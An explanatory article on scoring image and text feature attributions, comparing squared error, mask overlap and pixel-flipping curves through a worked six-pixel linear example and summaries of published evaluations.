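# Scoring feature attributions: squared error against a reference, overlap with an annotated region, and pixel-flipping curves

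## What a feature attribution claims and how it can be wrong

A feature attribution is a vector with one number per input feature, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to one output of a model for one input. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels and the output is the score for one label, such as "dog"; in a text classifier, the features are words. The numbers for an image can be shown as a heat map over the picture. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a model to suggest a diagnosis, and an engineer might use one to learn why a classifier fails.

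Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing these numbers, and the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two attributions of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). Choosing a method therefore requires a way to score the candidates, and three kinds of score are in use. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between an attribution and a reference attribution taken as correct. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between the features that an attribution highlights and a mask, which is a region marked in advance as the part that should matter. Pixel flipping removes features one at a time, from highest to lowest attribution, and records the model's output after each step.

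### What the numbers are relative to

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution using the input to explain, $x$, and a second input, $x'$, that represents the absence of whatever $x$ contains. They motivate $x'$ by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A network needs a value for every input feature, so a removed feature needs a replacement value, often called the baseline, such as zero, the mean over the data or a blurred copy.

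An attribution depends on the input it is measured from, so two attributions can differ without either being a mistake. For example, Sarpong and Commey take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). The integrated gradients method, described below, gives each feature 1/2 when the attribution is measured from (0, 0). When it is measured from (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second feature differs between (1, 0) and (1, 1).

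Nine methods will come up repeatedly:

- The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, at the input.
- Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's own value.
- Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slope along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies the average by the feature's change, $x_i - x_i'$.
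- Occlusion puts the replacement value in place of one feature, or one patch of features, and records how far the output falls.
- Grad-CAM takes the grids of activations in a late layer of an image network, weights each grid by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The map is coarse: 14 by 14 cells for the two networks that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give as examples.
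- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network's rectifiers, the units that pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the next layer down, keeping the total constant until it reaches the input.
- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches random groups of features off, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs with more weight on samples close to the original, and reports the coefficients.
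- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a family of techniques for estimating Shapley values, with absent features averaged out.

The plain gradient can be a poor guide to how much a feature contributed, because it measures the effect of a tiny change in that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only feature and moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1.

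### The Shapley value and completeness

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work: each employee's credit is a weighted average of the extra profit when he or she joins a group of colleagues. Put features in place of employees and the model's output in place of profit, and the Shapley value of a feature is its change to the output when it is added, averaged over all orders in which the features could be added. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features and $f(x_S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest take the replacement value,

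$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of the $n!$ possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two features. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with input (1, 3) and replacement value zero, so that the output goes from 0 to 1. If $x_1$ enters first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0, and $x_2$ then raises it to 1. If $x_2$ enters first, the output stays at min(0, 3) = 0, and $x_1$ then raises it to 1. Each feature adds 0 when it enters first and 1 when it enters second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. In the formula for $x_1$, the possible groups before it are the empty set and $\{x_2\}$, each with weight 1/2, so the sum is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1.

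Other methods attribute the same change differently. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so it alone moves the output, and integrated gradients assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented that method, concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". Occlusion gives (1, 1), since setting either feature to 0 reduces the output to 0.

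The Shapley values (½, ½) and the integrated gradients (1, 0) both add up to 1, the change in output. This property is completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Occlusion's attributions of (1, 1) add up to 2, which violates completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the magnitude and sign of an attribution their meaning, so that an attribution of 0.3 is 0.3 units of output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when the output is used as a quantity, as in a model that sets insurance premiums, and not just to pick the top label.

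This condition is still weak because it fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. In the example, (5, −4) would also satisfy it. Sarpong and Commey set out three further conditions that together leave only the Shapley value. Features that play interchangeable roles must receive equal amounts, a feature that never changes the output must receive zero, and the attribution for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Researchers disagree about whether this makes Shapley values the truth about a model.

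### Wrong order, wrong size, wrong place

Suppose the true contributions are available. An attribution may rank a minor feature above a major one. Pixel flipping is sensitive to this error because it uses the attribution only to decide which feature to remove next. Insertion, the reverse test, is also sensitive to it. Insertion starts from replacement values and restores features in order from highest attribution to lowest.

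An attribution may also have the wrong size. Doubling every number in a correct attribution preserves the ranking but makes every nonzero entry wrong. MSE against a reference attribution detects that error. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) compares methods with reference Shapley values using root mean squared error for size and a rank correlation for order. Order is enough for someone who only wants to know where to look first, but telling a customer how much of her premium is due to her age requires the size.

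The remaining error is that the high numbers fall outside the region that should matter. IoU measures this, but against a different standard. When the mask is hand-drawn, a person has decided what should matter, perhaps without ever having seen the model.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people think should matter. They argue that human judgement and human labels can only measure plausibility. People who could tell by eye whether an attribution was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the attribution. Labels reflect what people think the model should do, so they don't help explain its wrong answers. On this view, MSE and pixel flipping are meant to measure faithfulness, whether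 or not they succeed, while IoU against a human-drawn mask measures plausibility. Sarpong and Commey also point out that a method can get a perfect IoU score while the model relies on features outside the marked region.

Models do rely on features that an annotator would not mark. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An annotator asked to mark the words that bear on religion would have marked none of the three, so a method that correctly reported them would have scored lower. Images have the same problem in a milder form. Sundararajan and colleagues show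 an image of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlights the leaf, and they point out that an object's context may contribute to the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite mismatch, an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. A judge who sees such an explanation alongside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be in the worst position of all. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail to match it on some input. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness,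 which a numerical score at least has the right form to express.

### An example with six pixels

These errors are easy to see in a linear model small enough to check by hand. The model takes an image of six pixels, A to F, and computes $f(x) = w_A x_A + \dots + w_F x_F$, with no constant term. Removed pixels are replaced with zero, so the output is 0 when every pixel is removed. For the example image, the output is 10 and the exact contributions of the pixels are (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0). Pixel A, for instance, might have weight 8 and brightness 0.5. E and F have weight zero, so their brightness doesn't affect the output.

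A person draws a mask around the object, and it contains pixels B, C and E. The other three pixels are background. The model therefore relies most on A, a background pixel, and ignores E, an object pixel. Half of the output comes from the background.

Once zero is the replacement value, the exact contributions are uncontroversial because the model is linear. With a deep network, Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or artefacts of altering the input. They regard the artefacts as less of a concern in linear models, where removing a feature causes no strange interactions. Jacovi and Goldberg note that faithful heat maps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. They do not endorse that assumption for real networks, but it holds exactly in a linear model.

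Four of the methods give the same answer on a linear model with a zero replacement value: occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values. Ancona and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1, which also covers DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation.

- Occlusion: setting pixel $i$ to zero deletes the term $w_i x_i$ from the sum and leaves the others alone, so the output falls by $w_i x_i$.
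- Gradient times input: the slope with respect to pixel $i$ is $w_i$, and its product with the pixel's value is $w_i x_i$.
- Integrated gradients: the slope is $w_i$ at every point of the line from zero to the image, so its average is $w_i$, and the pixel's change is $x_i - 0$. The product is again $w_i x_i$.
- Shapley value: pixel $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ whichever pixels came before it, and the average of a constant is that constant.

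The plain gradient is not among them. It would give pixel A its weight of 8, where the contribution is 4.

The agreement also depends on which value counts as zero. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, compares each feature with its mean $\bar{x}_i$. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary a zero can be, using a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. For pixels where zero means black, zero is at least an easy reference value to picture.

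Now suppose that three methods, none of them exact, produce the following attributions for the image.

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the mask | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Exact contribution | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Offset" | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "Swapped" | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Object" | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

"Offset" adds 2 to the true value for every pixel, including the two that the model ignores. "Swapped" is exact for four pixels and moves 0.6 from A to B, just enough to reverse the order of the top two pixels. "Object" resembles what someone might write after studying the picture but not the model. It understates the background pixel A and credits E, which has no effect on the output. Each of the three attributions does best on one of the scores.

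## Drawing a pixel-flipping curve, and why it sees only the order

Pixel flipping needs a model, an input, an attribution and a replacement value. It needs no reference attribution and no mask, so anyone can run it on a real network whose true contributions nobody knows. The procedure is short:

1. Sort the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Record the model's output for the intact input.
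3. Put the replacement value in place of the first feature on the list, or the first group of features, and record the output again.
4. Continue down the list, without restoring anything, until every feature or some chosen fraction has gone.
5. Plot the output against the number of features removed and take the area under the curve.

If the features at the top of the list account for most of the output, the output drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small, so a small area is a good score.

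For the six-pixel image, the exact contributions rank A first. Removing A lowers the output from 10 to 6. Removing B then lowers it to 3, C to 1 and D to 0, and removing E and F changes nothing. The trapezoidal rule connects neighbouring points with straight lines, so each step adds the mean of the outputs before and after it: 8 + 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 15. Dividing by 60 (the starting output of 10 times the six steps) gives 0.25. If the output stayed at 10, the result would be 1.

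| Attribution | Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, … 6 removals | Area ÷ 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | A B C D E F | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| "Offset" | A B C D E F | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| "Swapped" | B A C D E F | 10, 7, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.267 |
| "Object" | B C E A D F | 10, 7, 5, 5, 1, 0, 0 | 0.383 |

"Offset" scores the same as the truth. "Swapped" scores worse, because one point of its curve is 7 instead of 6. "Object" ranks E third and A fourth, so the third removal is wasted on E.

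No order can do better than 0.25 on this image. After $k$ removals, a linear model's output is 10 minus the contributions of the removed pixels, so it is smallest when the $k$ largest contributions have been removed. When features interact, removing the largest contributions first no longer guarantees the lowest curve. For example, for $f = x_1x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement value, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. An exact Shapley attribution therefore ranks $x_3$ first, and removing features in that order gives outputs of 1.6, 1, 0, 0. Removing $x_1$ first, then $x_3$, gives 1.6, 0.6, 0, 0, which has a smaller area under the curve.

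### AOPC, deletion and insertion

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) used an early version of the test on binary inputs in the paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), from the same group, extended it to colour images by altering regions of the picture in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They wanted a measure that did not depend on a person's opinion of the heat map. For example, a heat map that covers the whole of a handwritten 3 looks sensible, but they regard it as useless for explaining the classification because it doesn't show which strokes separate a 3 from an 8. They therefore treat a heat map as an ordering of the picture's parts and test that ordering.

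Their score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Write $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ removals. In the form that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives for one input,

$$\text{AOPC}_L = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr],$$

with an average over draws if the replacement values are random. It is the mean drop in output over the first $L$ steps, counting the zero drop at the start, so here a large number is good. With $L = 6$ the exact and "offset" attributions get 50/7, or about 7.14, "swapped" gets 7 and "object" gets 6. That is the same ranking as before, and it has to be. When the removal runs to the end, every method starts from the same output and finishes at the same output, and both scores depend only on the sum of what lies between.

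Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heat map on three large image collections, and layer-wise relevance propagation beat both gradient magnitudes and deconvolution, an older method that runs a network's layers in reverse. All five researchers were among the six people who had introduced layer-wise relevance propagation. The result may still be right, but this pattern is common. Wang and Wang (2022) complain in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that many scores are introduced as by-products of a new attribution method, to show off its advantages.

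Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the names that most papers on images now use for the test. Their deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, and lower is better. Their insertion score is the area under the curve as pixels are restored, and higher is better. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value. For insertion, they started from a blurred image.

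A third variant, the least-relevant-first curve, removes the features with the lowest attributions first instead of the highest. A good attribution keeps the output high for as long as possible. This curve is the insertion curve read backwards. With six pixels, for example, restoring the top two gives the same input as removing the bottom four, since both leave two original pixels and four replacement values. The areas under the two curves are therefore equal for any model, provided that removal and insertion use the same replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues used different ones.

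In the six-pixel example, insertion adds no information beyond deletion. The model is additive, so restoring pixels raises the output by as much as removing them lowers it. The insertion area is therefore 1 minus the deletion area, which gives 0.75 for the truth, 0.733 for "swapped" and 0.617 for "object". In a network this relation can fail, because insertion tests whether the top features suffice for the output, while deletion tests whether the output needs them. Suppose an output depends on the larger of two features, both equal to 1. Restoring either one brings back the whole output, but removing one changes nothing until the other is removed too.

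### Two protocols from 2026

In the preprint *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) propose an attribution method for VMamba, a family of image classifiers that scan a picture as sequences in four directions. They test it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels that were not used for tuning. They sum each pixel's attributions over the three colour channels and rank the pixels by the absolute value of the sum. They then replace the pixels with the mean colour, 10% at a time, and record the logit of the predicted class, which is its raw score before softmax turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. Each picture gets two curves, the first replacing the most relevant pixels first and the second replacing the least relevant first. The score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first.

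The subtraction corrects for the damage that removing any pixels does to a picture. A random attribution should therefore score close to zero, and on the smaller of the two models it scores 0.01, from areas of 5.47 and 5.48. On the same model, MambaLIFT scores 4.16 and MambaLRP, an existing relevance-propagation method, scores 3.88. Integrated gradients scores 2.54 when its paths start from noise images but only 0.42 when they start from the mean colour. Gradient times input scores 0.12 and is above zero on 51% of the pictures, little better than chance.

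A single score can hide opposite results on the two curves. On the larger model, MambaLIFT leads MambaLRP by 3.81 to 3.72, but the lead comes entirely from the most-relevant-first curve, where lower is better (3.85 against 4.00). MambaLRP does better on the least-relevant-first curve, where higher is better (7.72 against 7.66). Kakati and Puhan chose the settings of both methods using this same score on a separate set of pictures, and most of the lead disappears when they replace pixels with a blur.

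Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, instead cut each picture into 50 superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike, and remove or restore a whole patch at a time. They record the class probability and report deletion and insertion separately. The main comparison uses 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures per model. When a method produces a number per pixel, they pool the numbers in each patch into one before sorting.

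On one of the models, CLIP ViT-L/14, a greedy search scores best, with an insertion area of 0.824 and a deletion area of 0.139. PhaseWin, a faster version of the search that needs about half as many runs of the model, gets 0.799 and 0.163. The plain gradient gets 0.440 and 0.478. At each step, the greedy search tries every remaining patch and takes the one that most improves the sum of two terms, the output with the chosen patches present and the fall in output with them absent. The insertion and deletion curves record these same quantities, so the search comes close to optimising the test directly. Its scores are therefore good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence that it explains the model better than the other methods do. The search also produces only an order of patches, so a method can get the best scores in this table without estimating how much any patch contributed.

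### Why the sizes drop out

When the features are single pixels, sorted by signed value, the pixel-flipping curve does not change if a strictly increasing function $g$ is applied to every entry of an attribution $\phi$. Doubling, adding 2 and cubing are all such functions. This is why "offset" ties with the truth.

Because $g$ is strictly increasing, $g(\phi_i) > g(\phi_j)$ exactly when $\phi_i > \phi_j$, and $g(\phi_i) = g(\phi_j)$ exactly when $\phi_i = \phi_j$. So sorting $g(\phi)$ gives the same list of pixels as sorting $\phi$, as long as the tie-breaking rule depends only on something fixed, such as the pixel's position. The input $x^{(k)}$ is the original with the first $k$ pixels of that list replaced, so it is the same for both attributions at every $k$. The model therefore returns the same outputs, and any number computed from them is also the same, including the deletion area,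 AOPC, the insertion area, and the difference between two orders.

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, prove the special case of adding a constant, for attributions between 0 and 1, and illustrate it with a photograph of an oystercatcher. They add 5% and then 10% of the largest value to every pixel of a guided-backpropagation map, and an insertion score does not change. They regard this as a defect because the score does not penalize a method for spreading attribution over pixels the model does not use, and they propose a modified score, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, that takes the sizes of the attributions into account.

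The curve discards more than scale. The exact attribution of the six-pixel image adds up to 10, the change in output, while "offset" adds up to 22. Both have the same curve, so the curve cannot test completeness. Subtracting 5 from every exact contribution gives (−1, −2, −3, −4, −5, −5), in which every pixel counts against the label, but the curve is still 10, 6, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0. Replacing the contributions with 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 also leaves the score at 0.25.

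### Where sizes come back in

The proof assumes signed values, single pixels and removal by rank. Many implementations drop one of the three.

Adding a constant to every value can change the curve if pixels are sorted by absolute value, as Kakati and Puhan do. Shifting the exact attribution in this way can give (−1, −2, −3, −4, −5, −5). The largest absolute values are now at E and F, so those pixels go first and A goes last. The curve becomes 10, 10, 10, 9, 7, 4, 0, and the score goes from the best possible on this image to the worst, 0.75. Multiplying every value by a positive number still leaves the curve unchanged, because it multiplies all the absolute values by the same number and so preserves their order.

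Pooling over patches also makes the curve depend on more than the order of the pixels. Grouping the six pixels into the patches AF, BC and DE and adding the exact contributions in each gives 4, 5 and 1. BC is flipped first, and the output runs 10, 5, 1, 0. Squaring every contribution before adding keeps the pixels in the same order, because squaring is strictly increasing for non-negative numbers, but the sums become 16, 13 and 1. AF is then flipped first, and the output runs 10, 6, 1, 0. Adding 2 to each pixel's original contribution doesn't change the order of the patches, because each patch has two pixels and every sum rises by 4.

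The offset cancels only because the patches are the same size. With the patches A, B, C and DEF, the exact sums are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The "offset" attribution gives 6, 5, 4 and 7, so DEF goes first because it has the most pixels, even though it matters least. Superpixels follow the outlines in a picture and vary in size, so summing over them favours the big ones whenever an attribution has a positive background level. Averaging within each patch removes that bias, but squaring the attribution can still change the order.

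The last way is to remove pixels by value instead of by rank. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) splits the range of the heat map into bands a tenth wide and erases one band per step. In the example, dividing each attribution by its largest entry turns the exact contributions into 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. Several of the ten bands are then empty, and erasing from the top band down gives outputs of 10, 6, 6, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. "Offset" becomes 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.33. These values are closer to the top of the range, so the pixels are erased sooner, and the output runs 10, 6, 3, 3, 1, 0 and then stays at 0. As a fraction of the largest possible area, the truth scores 0.26 and "offset" 0.18, so the wrong attribution gets the better score. The plant-disease study reports an AOPC of 0.907 for its own method and less than 0.6 for every other.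 Some of that gap could come from how the methods spread their values over the range, since more of the leaf is erased in the early steps when a map has many high values.

In all of these cases the sizes affect the score, but none of them checks whether the sizes are right.

### Step size, output and sign

**Step size.** Removing one pixel at a time from a picture of 224 by 224 takes 50,176 runs of the model for each attribution, so nearly everyone removes pixels in groups. The order inside a group then has no effect. If the six pixels are removed two at a time, "swapped" removes A and B together, as the truth does, so its only error does not affect the score. A 10% step on a full-size picture removes about 5,000 pixels. According to Walker and colleagues, Petsiuk and colleagues remove 224 per step on a picture of that size. Step size also changes the score itself, so scores from different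 step sizes are not comparable. The truth gets 0.25 with single pixels and 0.267 with pairs, because the straight line between two points cuts across the dip in the curve.

The comparison also depends on where the removals stop. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports the area over only the first 5% and the first 20% of removals, on 565 test pictures, and lower is again better. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and TIBAV, a transformer-specific method, are nearly equal at 5% (8.10 and 8.13) but far apart at 20% (7.02 and 7.60). In the six-pixel example, stopping after one removal makes "swapped" and "object" equal, since both remove B first. Stopping early concentrates on the features that a user would look at but ignores everything ranked below them.

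When the removed units are small, the order determines the shape of the holes as well as which pixels go first. Wang and Wang removed pixels from ImageNet pictures at random and found that the output of a VGG-16 network at first fell faster than when they followed Grad-CAM, whose smooth map removes solid areas. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which also pick out scattered pixels, beat the methods that pick out connected ones. To separate the effect of location from that of scatter, they took the top $N$ pixels according to Grad-CAM and removed a random selection from within that set. This lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or purely random removal, so both location and scatter mattered. A network that was never trained on photographs full of pinholes may lose confidence because of the pinholes themselves, and this loss improves the pixel-flipping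 score of whichever method made them.

A pixel-flipping curve can plot the label's logit, its probability or the model's accuracy, and accuracy is the worst choice. For example, the six-pixel image could have a rival label whose score is also a sum over pixels, with 4 from A, 4 from E and nothing from the rest. The correct label then scores 10 and the rival 8. Removing A, the largest contributor, lowers both scores by 4, so the model is still right, by 6 to 4. Removing B first, as "swapped" does, lowers only the correct label's score, and the rival leads by 8 to 7. "Swapped" now does better on accuracy than the exact contributions. Wang and Wang argue more generally that an attribution for one label contains no information about the others, while accuracy depends on all of them, so the test can fail even for a linear model.

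Probability has a milder form of the same problem, since softmax also compares labels, and it barely changes when it is close to 1. If the rival's score stays at 0, an output of 10 means a probability of 0.99995, 7 means 0.9991 and 6 means 0.9975. The difference between removing A first and removing B first nearly disappears, and the deletion areas of the truth and "swapped" are 0.7385 and 0.7388. A logit keeps the difference, but it can fall along with every other logit, leaving the model's decision no less certain than before. Logits also have no fixed range, so pictures with large logits dominate the average unless each curve is divided by its starting value, as with the 60 above. The logit is the natural output to record for an attribution that claims to divide up a logit. Probability is better when the question is what would change the prediction that users see.

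**Signed or absolute sorting.** Signed sorting suits a test that measures how far the output falls as pixels are removed. A pixel that counts against the label comes last, because removing it raises the output. Absolute sorting puts that pixel near the top, among the pixels that most support the label, and the rise it causes cancels part of the fall they cause. An attribution that correctly includes opposing evidence can then score worse than one that omits it. Absolute sorting does make sense for methods that give no direction, such as the gradient magnitudes in the comparison by Samek and colleagues, where the two orders are the same. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a large part of the image may be tied, and the tail of the curve then depends on the tie-breaking rule.

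The quantity used to sort the features should also be a contribution, whatever its sign. Wang and Wang point out that in a linear model, sorting by $w_i x_i$ makes the curve fall as fast as possible, while sorting by the weight $w_i$, the plain gradient, generally does not. A poor flipping score for a gradient may mean only that the gradient measures something other than contribution.

### When the order is enough

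Some users need only the order of the features. An engineer who suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut looks at just the top few. The developer of the newsgroup classifier who finds "Posting" near the top of the list knows to remove it from the training data, whether its attribution is 0.1 or 0.3. Samek and colleagues mention another such use, running a computationally intensive algorithm only on the highest-ranked regions of a heat map.

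Scoring the whole curve may even be too strict for such a user. If the plan is to show two pixels, the relevant number is the output after two removals, which is 3 for the exact contributions, "offset" and "swapped", and 5 for "object". "Swapped" picks the right two pixels, and their order doesn't matter to someone who will look at both.

Choosing how many features to show depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. In the exact contributions, A and B account for 7 of the 10 units of output, and a user might reasonably stop there. In "offset" they account for 11 of 22, which suggests that half the explanation is still missing. A pixel-flipping curve can't show which of the two is right, because both put the features in the same order.

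## Choosing what replaces a removed pixel

An image classifier has no setting for a missing pixel, and every number that code can write in its place is some colour. The usual choices are:

- Zero, which is black if the code alters the raw picture. Many pipelines first subtract the average colour of the training data, and a zero written after that step is the average colour instead.
- A mean, either of the whole dataset or of the picture itself.
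- A blurred copy of the picture, which keeps the large shapes and loses the detail.
- Noise, which can take the place of the pixel's value or be an addition to it.
- Inpainting, which fills the hole from its surroundings, by simple interpolation or with a generative model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a simple version to avoid visual artefacts.

All of these replacements can produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 network's accuracy was 76.68% on intact photographs and 0.5% on the altered ones. Networks of the same design, trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore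 still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it. A pixel-flipping curve doesn't separate a fall in output caused by losing an important pixel from one caused by the altered image being out of distribution.

### How far the ranking depends on the replacement

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 validation images and changing only the replacement. The 11 replacements were zero, a random colour, uniform noise, normal noise, the dataset's mean colour, the image's own mean colour, the median colour, two ways of shuffling pixels (across the whole image or only nearby), and two ways of scrambling the image's spatial frequencies. The ranking of methods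 by deletion score changed so much between replacements that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the replacement.

The insertion ranking, computed with the same 11 replacements on 14,000 explanations, was much steadier, but Picard and colleagues don't see this as an advantage. For every altered picture, they measured the distance, in the network's own features, to the nearest training picture. Pictures that were out of distribution by this measure contributed about 80% of the insertion score and about 20% of the deletion score. With a good attribution, the output in an insertion test rises while replacement values still cover most of the picture. In their view, insertion rewards the methods that bring the picture back into distribution in the fewest steps. Its ranking could then be stable because it measures this same artefact whichever replacement is used.

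The 80% figures show where the area accumulates, but the methods may differ elsewhere. Two deletion curves, for example, may separate mainly in later steps that add little area. The figures are still a good reason not to assume that a stable insertion ranking is correct. The stability also seems to depend on the network. On a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the insertion ranking changed somewhat more, and the deletion ranking was as unreliable as before.

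Picard and colleagues then looked for a replacement that removes information, which they measured by the fall in the logits, without making the picture strange to the network. None of the 11 replacements did both, and those that removed more information generally produced stranger pictures. The ResNet also confidently labeled most pictures made only of a replacement, even though they look empty to a person.

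### Different winners in a linear model

The dependence doesn't come only from the complexity of deep networks. In a linear model, changing pixel $i$ from $x_i$ to $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i),$$

whatever values the other pixels have. The deletion area is smallest when pixels go in descending order of this quantity, so each choice of $r_i$ determines which attributions can win.

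When $r_i = 0$, removing pixel $i$ lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, and Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and RISE are all optimal. RISE, introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues, scores a pixel by averaging the model's output over random masks that leave that pixel visible. In a linear model with half the pixels masked on average, each pixel's score is half its contribution plus a constant that is the same for every pixel. The scores for the six-pixel image are (7, 6.5, 6, 5.5, 5, 5), which rank the pixels correctly and so achieve the best possible pixel-flipping score.

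Suppose instead that the code adds noise with mean $m$ to the pixel. The output then changes by $w_i m$ on average, which depends on the weight but not on the pixel's own brightness. The weight is the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad gives the same attribution in a linear model because the slope is the same at every noisy copy. Picard and colleagues conclude that these two methods are optimal for noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but their proof has a sign error. Such noise has a mean of +½, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive. Altering the pixels with the largest weights first therefore makes the output rise fastest, and the gradient's order gives the largest deletion area rather than the smallest. Their conclusion is right for noise that darkens the picture. Gradient times input is no longer optimal in either case, so their larger point still holds.

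The six-pixel image shows the effect when each pixel's contribution is its weight times its brightness. Pixel A keeps its weight of 8 and brightness of 0.5.

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (plain gradient) | 8 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | any | any |
| Fall in output, pixel set to black (0) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output, pixel darkened by 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
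| Fall in output, pixel set to mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | −2 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

With black as the replacement, gradient times input removes A first and scores 0.25, while the gradient removes B first and scores 0.283 (lower is better). With noise that darkens each pixel by 0.1 on average, the gradient scores better, at 0.809 against 0.816 for gradient times input.

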